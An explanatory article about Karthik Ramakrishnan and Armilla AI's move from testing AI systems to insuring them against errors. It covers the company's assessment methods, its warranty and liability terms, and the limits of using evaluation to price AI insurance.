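# Karthik Ramakrishnan on independent assessment of AI systems

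## Who is Karthik Ramakrishnan, and why did his company move from testing AI to insuring it?

Karthik Ramakrishnan is the co-founder and chief executive of Armilla AI, a Toronto company that insures businesses against mistakes made by AI systems. Armilla started in 2020 by testing other companies' AI for errors, unfair treatment and fragility, and later began selling insurance. Ramakrishnan argues that the testing makes the insurance possible. Insurers normally price a risk using years of past claims, and AI has few of those, but someone who has examined a system closely can estimate how likely it is to fail and charge accordingly. Most public information about the company comes from Armilla, its investors and its insurance partners, all of whom have an interest in its success.

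### From building AI to testing it

Before Armilla, Ramakrishnan spent more than 15 years helping companies adopt AI. He founded several AI businesses and held leadership roles at the consultancy Deloitte and at Element AI, according to Advocis' short biography, *Karthik Ramakrishnan*. Element AI built AI applications for large corporations, according to Ivey Business School's *Element AI* (2018). Its co-founders included Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner.

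Ramakrishnan traces his interest in AI risk to 2017–2019, when he built applications with Bengio for clients in various industries. He gave this account in Drabik's *Insurance for AI?*, a 2025 interview for the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries in property and liability insurance. Clients kept telling him that the systems had flaws. He says the systems are probabilistic, meaning they produce the answer that their training makes likely, whereas a payroll program calculates a sum by fixed rules. Any such system, however good, will give some wrong answers. He still expected companies to automate their work with AI, which left the question of who would pay for the mistakes.

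His example is an AI system that adds a zero to a $10,000 insurance claim, making it $100,000. A clerk might catch the error, but if the next steps are also automated, each may accept the larger figure, and a small error can become a serious loss. An insurer needs to know both how often the system makes this error and how much it costs. The frequency is a property of the system, and a tester can try to measure it. The cost depends on the business around the system, particularly how many automated steps follow and whether a person checks any of them.

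Ramakrishnan told Drabik that the link to insurance came from friends in that industry. They said that if he was right about automation, insurers would eventually have to rethink how they underwrite a company, meaning how they decide whether to insure it, at what price and on what terms. The losses might look the same from outside, but they would have a new cause. He says he had never considered insurance before. He gave this account in 2025, when Armilla was already selling insurance. Nothing in the company's first announcement suggests that it planned to sell insurance.

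In that announcement, from October 2021, Armilla AI presented itself as a maker of software for testing machine-learning models, with US$1.5 million in funding. Dan Adamson was chief executive and Ramakrishnan was chief product officer. The software ran more than 50 tests, both before and after a model went into use. Ramakrishnan said the company had found hidden biases in data that counted against new immigrants in credit decisions, and models that charged single women more for home insurance. He named no clients and gave no figures. Bengio called for companies to put as much attention and money into independent validation as into building models. His reputation gives his support weight, but he was by then an investor in Armilla. Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, later announced a partnership with Armilla on testing methods.

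Four words recur in everything Armilla has offered since. Take a program that answers the telephone at a pizzeria and writes down the orders.

- Accuracy is how often it gets the order right.
- Robustness is how well it keeps working on inputs that are altered, incomplete or unlike its training data, such as a bad line or a caller who switches languages halfway.
- Bias is a systematic difference in how well or how fairly it treats different groups, for instance if it garbles the orders of callers with one accent far more often than the rest.
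- Drift is a change in its performance after it goes into use, because its inputs, the world or the underlying model has changed. The restaurant brings in a new menu and the program goes on hearing the old dishes.

A good score on one of these can hide a bad score on another. A program that gets 97 orders in 100 right may make nearly all its mistakes with the same small group of customers. In an interview with The Insurer TV that Armilla AI (2024) wrote up on its site, Ramakrishnan called robustness the most important thing to test. He said that a model which copes with unfamiliar data is less risky than one that "loses its mind".

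### What makes an assessment "third-party"

A third-party assessment is an examination of an AI system by an organisation that neither built it nor uses it. The term comes from the older practice of checking products against standards, in which the supplier is the first party and the buyer is the second. *Learn the Basics*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds the condition that the third party has no interest in the transactions between the other two.

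Developers also test their own systems, which they usually know better than any outsider does, but they have a commercial interest in the results. When a supplier vouches for its own product, the result is called a supplier's declaration of conformity, according to StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches*. By this measure, Armilla's first product was an aid to self-testing, since a bank that runs purchased software on its own model is still assessing its own work. The company moved closer to third-party assessment when it began to examine systems itself. By October 2024, AI companies were sending Armilla their products and receiving its stamp of approval if the products complied with regulations and met industry standards, Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Armilla AI hires TD executive as it chases insurance business*.

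Certification goes further than assessment because a third party attests that a product, process or person meets a written standard. An assessment can simply describe what the assessor found, without a pass mark. Public backing for certifying AI assurance is still limited in some areas. The British government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025, and the law firm Burges Salmon, in *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, notes that it puts professional certification for individual assessors first. Certifying assurance processes and accrediting the firms that do the work are later goals. Anyone who sees an AI product labelled "certified" therefore has to ask who certified it and against what standard.

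An insurer promises to pay if an AI system causes a loss that the policy covers. It doesn't promise that the system is good, and it may be willing to insure a mediocre one at a higher premium. An assessment can show a buyer what is likely to go wrong, but the buyer still bears the cost when it does.

### The move into insurance

Armilla moved into insurance through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many separate insurers, organised as syndicates, take on unusual risks. In 2023 the company joined the Lloyd's Lab, a ten-week programme in which start-ups develop insurance products with help from people in the market. According to the Lloyd's page *Armilla AI*, the company designed two products there, a warranty and a liability policy. Armilla Assurance (2023), as the company then called itself, launched the warranty first, on 28 September 2023. It was a performance warranty, which promises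 to compensate the buyer if an AI product falls below stated measures, and it was backed by the insurers Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer. At the launch, Ramakrishnan repeated his earlier view that no AI model is perfect and said that somebody should therefore guarantee it.

That left one company doing work that pulled in two directions. Armilla also sold tools that guarded language models against false or harmful answers, and in April 2024 it moved these into a separate firm, AutoAlign. Adamson told VentureBeat, in *AutoAlign spins off from Armilla, launches AI security platform Sidecar*, that there was "an inherent conflict" in making AI systems more robust and then insuring them. The worry is easy to follow. A firm that has just strengthened a model has every reason to think well of it when the time comes to set the premium. Adamson went to lead AutoAlign, and Ramakrishnan took over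 from him as chief executive of Armilla AI, according to BetaKit's *AutoAlign spins off from Armilla AI, launches firewall solution for LLMs*. (The titles do not quite line up: the warranty announcement had already called Ramakrishnan chief executive of Armilla Assurance seven months earlier.)

The split separated repair from insurance, but Armilla continued to both assess and insure products. A company that earns money by insuring a product it has examined has an interest in the deal, so it does not meet the stricter American definition of a third party. People accept that house insurers send surveyors, but they don't treat the surveyor's report as a neutral verdict on the house.

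In October 2024 Ramakrishnan explained the change of business to The Insurer TV. Armilla AI's write-up calls it a "strategic pivot" from measuring the risk of AI systems to insuring it, and attributes it to growing liability and doubt about what existing policies cover. On liability, he counted 140 to 150 active AI-related lawsuits in the United States, over copyright, bias, discrimination and misuse. He also pointed to Air Canada, which had lost a dispute with a customer misinformed by its chatbot.

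On the second, he discussed two common kinds of business insurance. Cyber policies cover break-ins, leaks and interrupted business. When a chatbot invents a refund policy, there has been no break-in, so the event that cyber insurance is designed for hasn't occurred. Errors-and-omissions (E&O) policies, which cover claims that a firm did its professional work badly, come closer, but he said their wording neither includes nor excludes AI. Prospective customers told him that they struggled to get a clear answer from their insurers.

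This complaint is narrower than the write-up's headline claim that most AI coverage is unfit for purpose. Ramakrishnan did not say that E&O insurers would refuse to pay. In 2025 he even described AI risks as "silently covered" by technology E&O policies, though inadequately (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*).

An independent study published in September 2026 also found that most of the market has declared no position on AI losses, as Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND based the study on insurers' regulatory filings. They could use the filings to identify directly which insurers exclude AI, but they inferred the silent group by elimination, so its size is less certain than its existence.

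People disagree about what this silence means for a policyholder. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that several existing kinds of liability insurance already cover AI liability precisely because the policies do not mention AI. They predict that worries about insuring it will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted, though they expect specific AI policies to grow, as cyber insurance did. They and Ramakrishnan more or less agree on the policies' wording, but they think silence mostly means that the insurer pays. Ramakrishnan sees it as a problem because a company cannot be sure it is covered until it has a claim, and he sells insurance meant to remove that uncertainty.

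Their argument is weaker wherever an insurer excludes AI from its policies. American International Group, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims, according to Ross (2026), citing the Financial Times. The gap that Ramakrishnan described in 2024 was mainly doubt about whether policies covered AI. Customers of an insurer that adopts such exclusions have no cover for the excluded claims, while everyone else is still in doubt.

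### An insurer that does not carry the risk

Armilla is a managing general agent (MGA), a firm that underwrites and issues policies on behalf of insurers, which carry the risk. At Lloyd's, such a firm is called a coverholder. Lloyd's explains in *Coverholders* that the managing agent running a syndicate signs a contract, called a binding authority, that lets the coverholder commit the syndicate to policies within agreed limits and sometimes handle claims. To become a coverholder, a firm needs a Lloyd's broker and a managing agent as sponsors, and must pass a review of its business plans, finances and operations. The coverholder acts for the managing agent, not the customer, according to *LLM1100*, a page in the manual of HMRC, the British tax authority.

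So Armilla's staff assess the AI system, and insurers pay if the assessment is wrong. Experienced insurers have examined Armilla's methods and put capital behind them, which is some evidence of good judgement and more than most AI assessors can show. But that evidence is weaker because Armilla itself avoids much of the cost of a mistake, and because Chaucer, the insurer closest to it, is not independent. Chaucer (2025) says it sponsored Armilla's application to become a coverholder, and BetaKit's *Y Combinator and Yoshua Bengio-backed Armilla AI secures $6 million CAD* reports that Chaucer had already invested in the company.

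Armilla became a coverholder in 2024. On 22 April 2025, Armilla and Chaucer launched AI liability insurance, which covers claims that third parties bring over harm caused by an AI system. The warranty had compensated only the buyer of a product. In January 2026, Armilla raised its maximum cover to US$25 million per organisation (Armilla AI, 2026).

In the same month that Ramakrishnan described the pivot to The Insurer TV, Hemmadi found that Armilla, with a staff of 12, was still selling assessments alongside warranties. A business-school case published a year later is about whether Ramakrishnan should concentrate on assurance, invest in insurance or try to do both. In their summary, the Lawrence National Centre for Policy and Management's *Case Study* (2025), the publishers call assurance the "proven" product and insurance the "emerging" market.

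By November 2026, Armilla AI's *About Armilla* page described the company as an "AI liability insurance specialist" with a single focus, backed by Chaucer, AXIS Capital and Convex. Armilla says there that it spent its "first years" on evaluation and completed more than 500 evaluations across regulated industries, the same figure it gave in January. Its underwriters still technically evaluate each system they price, but they now do so to decide whether Armilla should offer a policy.

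## How does Armilla assess an AI system?

Armilla's staff first ask the client about the data and models behind the system, what customers use it for, and how the developers built and checked it. They then write a test plan for that use and run the tests. Armilla calls the plan a blueprint and designs it so that non-technical staff can follow it. The client gets a report to show its own customers and, if the system passes, a badge marked "Armilla Verified". Armilla AI's *Guarantee performance, accelerate sales*, a web page for companies that sell AI products, describes these steps and says they can take as little as one week. Armilla AI's earlier *Armilla Launches Armilla Guaranteed™* (2023) said the assessment took "just a few hours", which may have covered only the automated tests. A week allows time for many automated tests, but not for observing how a system performs with new customers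 or after a change of season.

The questions come first because a tester can't recognise a mistake without knowing what the system is meant to do. The same language model might summarise medical notes for one company and draft advertisements for another, and an invented detail that is dangerous in the notes may not matter in an advertisement. The software around the model can fail too. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a post from the British government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), calls for testing the whole system, including its interfaces and infrastructure, as well as evaluating the model.

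Armilla assesses more than 100 risk factors in seven groups. Four concern the model's behaviour: accuracy, bias, security, and how easily people can explain its answers. The other three concern the system's purpose and performance targets, the company's processes, and how people monitor the system once it is running.

Ramakrishnan gave the Wall Street Journal a shorter list. *Is Your AI Model Going Off the Rails?* (Lin, 2023) reported that Armilla looked at eight factors and named four of them: the training data, who built the model, how it performs in testing, and how the customer uses it. Only one of these four is a test result, so Armilla's underwriters could judge two models with identical scores very differently.

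Clients seem to want the report mainly to help them win customers. In Armilla AI's *Accend's Business Risk Evaluation System* (2024), co-founder Joseph Zhou explains that Accend, whose software rates the risk of doing business with a company, needed an independent audit to bid for work from a large financial technology firm. The badge is harder to interpret because Armilla sometimes calls it a certification but has not published a pass mark. Armilla says it assessed one client in line with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, but that framework is voluntary guidance and sets no minimum score for a model.

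Armilla AI's *Assess Risk With the AI Experts* advertises both "objective validation" and specialists who help the client address weaknesses and improve the model's performance. This offer is in tension with the reason Adamson gave for the AutoAlign spin-off in 2024, which was that strengthening AI systems conflicts with insuring them. Giving advice creates the same kind of conflict, though a smaller one than selling repair software.

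### Measuring accuracy, robustness, bias and drift

Armilla's fullest published account of its tests concerns Private AI, which sells software that finds and removes personal information in documents. To measure the accuracy of such software, a tester runs it on an unmarked copy of a text and compares the result with a copy in which someone has already marked every name, address and account number. According to Armilla AI's *Private AI’s PII Redaction Model* (2024), Armilla used datasets from Private AI, from outside sources and from its own collection. This mix strengthens the test, because a developer's test data may closely resemble its training data and so overstate the model's accuracy.

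Armilla calculated precision (the share of flagged items that are personal information) and recall (the share of personal information that the software finds). A tester needs both because software that blacked out every word would have perfect recall but produce a useless page. The main measure was the percentage of personal information that the software missed.

Armilla published no figure for how much the software missed, but its client, Private AI, did. On the company's site, Graciano (2024), in *Independent Review Certifies Private AI's PII Identification Model as Secure and Reliable*, reported that the software missed less than 1% in a test set of 109,000 words drawn from medical transcripts, financial transactions, Twitter posts and other texts. That 1% is a share of all the words, though, and most words in a document aren't personal. If 5% of them were (5,450 words), missing 1% of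 the total (1,090 words) would mean missing a fifth of what the software was supposed to find. The real result may be far better, but a buyer can't tell from the published number.

To test robustness, the tester damages the inputs and measures performance again. Armilla altered the capitalisation of Private AI's texts and tried the software on misspellings and on the errors that scanners make when they turn a printed page into text. It reported that performance fell in proportion to the damage, and called this an exceptionally high degree of resilience. A proportional fall doesn't by itself show resilience, because software that lost three points of accuracy for every 1% of words damaged would fit that description and still be fragile. The result does suggest that performance didn't suddenly collapse within the range that Armilla tried.

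Accend's software needed a further check because it relies on a language model, and language models can answer the same question differently each time. Armilla ran the software repeatedly and found slight variation in how it classified companies, but says the risk assessments were consistent. When Armilla altered the inputs or left parts of them out, accuracy stayed high. Armilla doesn't report an accuracy score, the number of runs or a measure of the variation.

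Ramakrishnan thinks robustness matters most because a model may meet unfamiliar data. An accuracy score holds only for inputs like those in the test. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that machine learning usually relies on a model meeting the same kind of data in use as in training. A business can't guarantee that, and an insurer is promising to pay for next year's mistakes on inputs that nobody has seen yet. Michael Berger, who runs the AI insurance business of the reinsurer Munich Re, similarly told Lin that to price insurance for a model, he needs a reliable estimate of its uncertainty on new data.

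So a competitor supports Ramakrishnan's reasoning. But the tester has to choose the unfamiliar data. It is easy to produce thousands of misspellings, but the input that leads to a lawsuit may be one that nobody thought of. Robustness also doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. For example, a lending model is robust but unfair if it underrates the same group of applicants on both clean and damaged data.

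To find that kind of fault, the tester splits the results by group and compares them. Armilla checked whether Private AI's software worked equally well on names associated with different demographic groups, and found "no significant biases". How reassuring that is depends on how many names it tried. If the software missed one name in 50 from one group and three in 50 from another, chance could easily explain the difference, and a tester could fairly call it insignificant. If the same rates held across millions of documents, one group would have three times as many names exposed. Armilla has not published the number of names or the size of gap that it would have counted as significant. (Hiring audits in New York City use a different comparison, the impact ratio, which concerns who gets selected and not whose answers are correct.)

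Detecting drift takes at least two measurements. A tester might record a system's accuracy in January, repeat the test on fresh data in June, and compare the results. Before deployment, a tester can only estimate how likely drift is. Robustness tests help, since a model that performs poorly on slightly altered data will probably do the same when its customers change. The opening questions also help, particularly how often a supplier updates the underlying model and whether anyone checks the results. A developer with good records can also train a model on older cases and test it on later ones, although this only shows how it would have handled past changes.

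*Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, by Armilla AI, includes an invented example of the problem. A lender's model starts misclassifying loan applicants after its input data shift, and a partner bank claims for its losses. An assessor could have tested that model carefully the month before and found nothing wrong. Armilla's announcements about Private AI, Accend and the lending company MKIII each describe one assessment and no later measurement. Armilla AI says that Accend monitors its own system's performance, and counted this in the company's favour.

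### What Armilla measured and what its clients promised

Some of the numbers in Armilla's publicity come from its clients. When Armilla launched its warranty in 2023, it used the example of BUDDI AI, whose software assigns billing codes to patients' medical charts. BUDDI AI promised hospitals that it would code more than 70% of their charts automatically each month, at 95% accuracy. Armilla describes the 95% as BUDDI AI's guarantee and reports no test result.

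The promise is ambiguous because the 95% could refer to whole charts or to individual codes. For example, a hospital might have 1,000 charts a month, of which the software codes 700. If 95% of those charts are correct, about 35 will contain a mistake. If 95% of the individual codes are correct and each chart has five, only about 77% of the charts will be entirely correct, assuming errors fall at random, which leaves about 160 with a mistake.

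MKIII's model predicts whether borrowers will default, and credit unions use it to decide on loans. It evaluates more than 4,000 variables about a borrower and draws on over 5 million past loan records, according to Armilla AI (2025). These figures describe MKIII's product, not the size of Armilla's test. Armilla says it assessed the model's performance, fairness and robustness, and measured its accuracy across different kinds of borrower. The warranty pays if accuracy falls below what Armilla calls "Armilla-verified thresholds", but Armilla has published neither the thresholds nor the accuracy it measured.

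Even an accuracy figure would need context, because accuracy is a poor measure when few borrowers default, as the newsletter Fintech Takes points out. If three borrowers in 100 default, a model that predicts that everyone will repay is 97% accurate and worthless to a lender. A credit union would want to know how many of the defaults the model predicted and how many good borrowers it rejected. It would also want those results for each group of borrowers, as Purdue University's *Making AI Credit Decisions Fairer Without Sacrificing Performance* advises.

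Armilla has not released a full report on any of these systems. Clients may have good reasons to keep the details private, such as protecting customer data or hiding their product's weaknesses from competitors. But *Independent Evaluations*, from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, calls disclosure of an audit's scope and method critical for understanding and comparing evaluations. Armilla's announcements usually name the properties it tested but omit sample sizes and pass marks, so a buyer choosing between two "Verified" products has little to compare.

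Armilla hasn't said how many different systems its 500-plus evaluations covered or how many failed, and confidentiality doesn't explain that omission either. The Private AI and Accend announcements both report a pass in every area, as expected, since a company that fails has no reason to advertise it. The failure rate matters because a badge is less informative if nearly every applicant receives it. The most useful number would be how many systems passed and then went wrong in use, because it would show whether Armilla's tests predict such problems.

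### Evidence from other assessors

Armilla uses outside assessments as well as its own. In October 2025, Armilla AI's *Building the Infrastructure for Insurable AI* announced a partnership programme that lets data from outside assurance firms go straight into Armilla's underwriting. Armilla had previously offered its warranty to companies that adopted an assessment from the non-profit Responsible AI Institute, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *RAI Institute Partners with Armilla AI to Scale Adoption*.

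The first partner was Trustible, which sells governance software. Companies use it to list their AI systems, work out which laws apply to them and prepare for audits. Ramakrishnan said in Armilla AI (2025) that the partnership would help ground Armilla's cover in "real governance practices". A Trustible customer can show an insurer that it knows what AI it has and who is responsible for it, but the insurer still has to find out how often the AI is wrong.

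Armilla's underwriters now combine their own qualitative and quantitative measures with customers' audits, monitoring records and evidence of good governance, according to Armilla AI's *Let's Build the Market for Insurable AI Together*. They also use Armilla's databases of AI incidents, lawsuits and regulation. Armilla still promises a technical review of each system, but that could range from running a full set of tests to reading somebody else's results. It has not explained how it weighs the different kinds of evidence, or whether strong documentation from a partner can replace a test.

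The partners have a commercial interest too. Armilla tells them that their services could earn clients lower premiums, and offers to refer clients who need their tools. An auditor therefore has some reason to keep both the client and the insurer happy. Armilla has a reason to be strict, since bad evidence could lead it to misprice a policy. However, the insurers behind it would bear most of the loss.

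In December 2025 Armilla announced that it was working with A-LIGN, which certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. By then more than 200 organisations had obtained certificates voluntarily, according to Armilla AI's *From ISO/IEC 42001 Certification to Insurable AI* (2025), and those certified through A-LIGN may qualify for better terms on Armilla's insurance. An auditor checks whether the organisation has put someone in charge of AI, assesses the risks, monitors performance and corrects problems, but doesn't have to establish that any particular model gives the right answers.

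The pizzeria from earlier could follow an excellent procedure for checking its telephone program every month and still have a program that gets one order in five wrong, while a competitor with no procedures might have bought a better program. But the first pizzeria will probably notice when a new menu causes errors, and the competitor may not. Certification is therefore most useful where testing is weakest, because a test before deployment can't detect later drift, but an auditor can at least check that somebody is looking for it. Armilla says it uses certificates alongside technical evaluation, which is sensible as long as the evaluation continues.

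One of Armilla's partners thinks that controlling AI risks early in development is necessary but insufficient. Philip Dawson (2026), Armilla's head of distribution, interviewed Gemma Galdon-Clavell, founder and chief executive of the AI auditing company Eticas, for *From Audit to Insurance* on Armilla's website. She told him that most efforts to control risks come at this early stage, when engineers clean the data, attack the model to find its weaknesses and add safeguards. But new risks appear when someone retrains the model, adapts it to a new setting or uses it for something it wasn't designed to do. She compares this to a car, which can be unsafe even with a good engine. Medicine deals with the same problem by running clinical trials and then continuing to monitor a vaccine after its release. In AI, she says, there is often no information about what happens after release, so developers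 can't tell whether their safeguards worked.

Galdon-Clavell didn't single out Armilla, but her argument applies to the tests it has published. Armilla measured how much personal information Private AI's software missed in a collection of texts. That wouldn't show whether a hospital clerk had come to trust the software and stopped checking files before sending them out. Galdon-Clavell has a commercial interest in the alternative, since Eticas sells audits of systems in use. Those audits are also difficult to do. Eticas has suggested to clients using language models in education that fewer than 2% of instances of harm or drift should go unidentified. To check this, an auditor would need people to read a sample of the conversations that had raised no alarm, which is slow and expensive.

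She also complained that most standards are either too general, about how an organisation is run, or too narrow, requiring obscure measurements that don't make AI safer. She named none, but ISO/IEC 42001 is one of the general ones. Armilla is trying to help fill the gap through the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June to turn broad standards into criteria that assessors can check. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose own products could be assessed against these criteria. Ramakrishnan said at the launch that AI systems become easier to insure as assessors judge them by credible, shared criteria. Shared criteria would also make Armilla's verdicts easier to compare with those of other assessors.

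By July, Armilla was making part of Galdon-Clavell's case itself. Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, wrote that insurers can't get the likelihood or cost of a failure from a benchmark score or a governance policy, and need evidence of how the system behaves in use. Appia plans to let companies reuse evidence, and how its members do this will show how seriously they take that need. If a developer shows that its language model meets the relevant criteria, a company that builds on the model can pass that evidence to its own customers. This saves repeating the same tests, but the evidence covers only the model, and somebody still has to test the product built on it.

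## Does evaluation have to come before insurance?

Evaluation doesn't always come first. Insurers have been covering AI for years without examining it, because most older policies don't mention it. Ramakrishnan's argument is about the harder job of pricing a policy that names AI as the risk when there are few past claims to go on.

The argument starts from that shortage, which stops an insurer from calculating a premium in the usual way. But the loss begins in a particular system, and a tester can examine that system beforehand to see how often it fails and on what inputs. The insurer can then use the results, along with experience of similar systems, to estimate how likely a costly failure is and how large the loss would be. If the insurer estimates a 4% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year, the expected loss is $4,000, and it charges that plus its expenses and a margin.

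Ramakrishnan told Thaler that Armilla can examine AI risk at its source and "project out the probability of that model failing". He said the company had deployed hundreds of AI systems, tested many of them, and gathered "a ton of data" on how failures and the resulting losses vary by industry and use. He told the Financial Times that his staff assess a model and "get comfortable with its probability of degradation" (*Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, 2025, reposted by Armilla). He thinks insurers need data, and he told Drabik that predicting how a model will fail takes a lot of it. He proposes using test records where other insurers use claims records.

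Ramakrishnan has plainly said that evaluation helps an insurer set a price. In these interviews he doesn't say that an insurer can't set one without it, although he told The Insurer TV in 2024 that established insurers were relying on rules of thumb. The claim that evaluation is necessary is an inference from Armilla's practice of reviewing every system it prices. The claim that the evaluator must be independent is also an inference. Armilla AI said in January 2026 that each policy includes "independent AI system certification", but this is the company's own description, and "independent" here can only mean independent of the client.

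Others in the industry do make the stronger claims. In Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, Ed Pocock of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re said, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." He was discussing powerful models that their developers share only with selected partners. But Pocock added that insurers without access might charge extra for the uncertainty, which means they could still set a price, though a higher one for the customer.

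A price like that can also drive away the customers with the safest chatbots. Suppose half of all chatbots have a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 claim and the other half have a 10% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge at least $6,000. Companies that know their chatbot is in the safer half, with an expected loss of $2,000, may decide to go without insurance. The insurer then collects $6,000 each from clients who cost it an average of $10,000. Economists call this adverse selection, and it happens because clients know more about their own risk than the insurer does. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research organisation the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), identifies this information gap as the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. Evaluation is a direct remedy if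 it accurately separates safer systems from riskier ones.

### How the evaluation sets the terms

Armilla's assessment produces both a price and the standard for deciding whether the insurers owe anything. Lin reported that under the 2023 warranty, a customer whose AI product failed could recover up to the licence fees it had paid. One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024), a broker's document, gives the details but warns that terms could change. The 2025 liability policy covers a different kind of loss.

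| | Sample warranty, June 2024 | Liability policy, launched April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the cover | The buyer of an AI product | A company that builds or uses AI |
| What triggers payment | The product misses the performance or fairness measures in Armilla's assessment | A third party claims for harm, and the AI has performed below initial expectations |
| What the insurers pay | A refund | Damages and legal fees |
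| Maximum | One year's cost of the product | $25 million per client (since January 2026) and $5 million per model |
| Price | 3–5% of the subscription, plus $10,000–$20,000 for the assessment | Not published |

On a $100,000 subscription, the warranty would have cost $3,000–$5,000 a year. If every claim led to a full refund, the insurers would lose money once more than 3–5% of warranties paid out, even before expenses. They were betting that products that passed Armilla's tests would seldom fail. The assessment cost several times as much as the premium, but One80 Intermediaries' terms required only one assessment fee per product, however many customers bought it. A $15,000 assessment split among ten buyers comes to $1,500 each. For a system with a single user, the assessment could easily cost more than the insurance is worth.

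The buyer of a warranty doesn't need to sue. Under ordinary errors-and-omissions cover, a customer would have to sue the technology provider to get at the insurance, as Michael Giuliano of the broker McGill and Partners explains in Weldon's *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (2025). Under the sample terms, the buyer notifies the vendor, gives it time to fix the problem and then applies to Armilla. But a refund may be tiny compared with the damage. A hospital that pays $100,000 a year for billing software could lose far more than that through wrong bills.

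Liability insurance is meant for larger losses where someone else has suffered the harm. At the launch, Chaucer and Armilla said their policy would cover hallucinations, drift and other failures of the AI to behave as expected, along with legal defence costs, Insurance Journal reported. But according to the Financial Times, the policy would pay for an AI tool's mistake only if the insurer judged that the tool had performed below initial expectations.

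Armilla AI may have loosened that condition since. In one of its current examples, a purchasing agent falls below an agreed level of accuracy and sends orders to the wrong suppliers. In another, a retailer's chatbot invents a refund policy, customers sue, and the insurance pays, with no mention of a threshold. Both examples are illustrations, and a real claim would depend on the wording of the client's policy.

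### Deciding whether accuracy has fallen

The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, a decline that could lead to payment. But a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a month at 95% accuracy gets 500 of them wrong, and the client is left with those errors because the insurer has already accepted that rate as normal. Armilla said its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss on the discount that its chatbot made up only if the chatbot had performed worse than expected, and one invented discount couldn't show that it had.

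A handful of answers could not show whether a chatbot's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 85% either. If somebody checks 20 answers and finds 17 correct, the score is 85%, but a chatbot that is still 95% accurate will get 17 or fewer right about 7.5% of the time. The opposite mistake is even more likely. A chatbot that has fallen to 85% will get 18 or more right about 40% of the time, and so will seem fine.

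A larger sample mostly solves this problem. With 200 answers, a chatbot that is still 95% accurate gets 180 or fewer right about 0.3% of the time. One whose accuracy has fallen to 85% gets more than 180 right about 1.5% of the time. These figures hold only if the checker picks the answers at random. If the sample consists of conversations that customers complained about, almost any chatbot will look inaccurate.

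The starting figure is uncertain as well. If a chatbot gets 190 out of 200 answers right in its first assessment, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 91% and 97%. The two sides could settle most of this in advance by agreeing on the sample size, who draws the sample and who marks it. Armilla hasn't published its rules on these points, which matter to a client as much as the headline limit of $25 million.

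### What a test can't tell an insurer

A test describes a system as it was when tested, but deployed systems change. The 2024 warranty dealt with this partly by lasting only a year and partly through exclusions. It didn't cover failures caused by the vendor modifying the model in a way that changed its performance. It also excluded use with data that was missing, inaccurate, incomplete or misleading compared with the data Armilla had evaluated. These exclusions keep the warranty closer to what Armilla tested, but they also remove some of the protection a buyer would most want. If an update made the software worse, the customer would get no refund under these terms, despite having no control over the update.

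Liability cover for drift is more generous and therefore harder to price. Logan Payne, a broker at Lockton, which sells Armilla's policies, told the Financial Times that technology policies wouldn't normally cover errors caused by a model adapting over time. Armilla's policy does cover them, which gives it an advantage. But a single assessment is weak evidence of how a system will change, so the insurer needs either continued monitoring or a good record of how similar systems have changed.

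The second difficulty is that a test's error rate doesn't determine how much a liability insurer will pay in claims. A chatbot that gives 100,000 answers a year and gets 5% of them wrong gives 5,000 wrong answers. If one wrong answer in 1,000 leads to a $10,000 claim, the insurer can expect five claims, costing $50,000 in total. If one in 100 does, the test result is the same, but the insurer can expect 50 claims, costing $500,000. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) reports a similar concern from the broker, which says that current evaluation methods were not originally developed for underwriting and favour measured performance over behaviour in real conditions.

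Ramakrishnan answers that Armilla has seen enough systems to estimate the losses too. This is plausible for failure rates, since the company can compare a new lending model with others it has tested. It is less convincing for costs, because a tester usually leaves before anyone sues. Armilla's underwriters therefore add information about lawsuits and incidents, but the public record has gaps. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for how an AI insurance market should work, notes that many cases settle out of court and that suits often take months or years to resolve. It calls loss data the foundation of any insurance market and says that insurers need it to refine their prices. Insurers could still use Ramakrishnan's method to set their first prices, before they have that data.

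Insurers often have to start with substitutes for claims data. *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* (Dawson and Wahl, 2026), an article on Armilla's website, cites a paper for the Center for Democracy & Technology in which Miranda Bogen and Tina Park observe that actuaries fall back on assumptions and substitute data when loss records are thin. According to the article, Bogen and Park also found that specialist insurers were using model evaluations to confirm that a risk was insurable, and that underwriters often handled each case individually because there was so little data across the field. On this account, evaluation is a sensible substitute for claims data, though its accuracy can be judged only by how the policies turn out.

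Nobody outside the companies can check that yet. Armilla hasn't published its number of claims, total paid out or ratio of losses to premiums. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 26 insurance products and exclusions that affect AI. They found that none of the products designed to cover AI had a published loss triangle, the standard table showing how the cost of each year's claims grows as more of them come in and settle. At the time, Armilla had been selling liability cover for less than two years. Munich Re has insured AI since 2018, but it doesn't publish separate loss figures for that business either.

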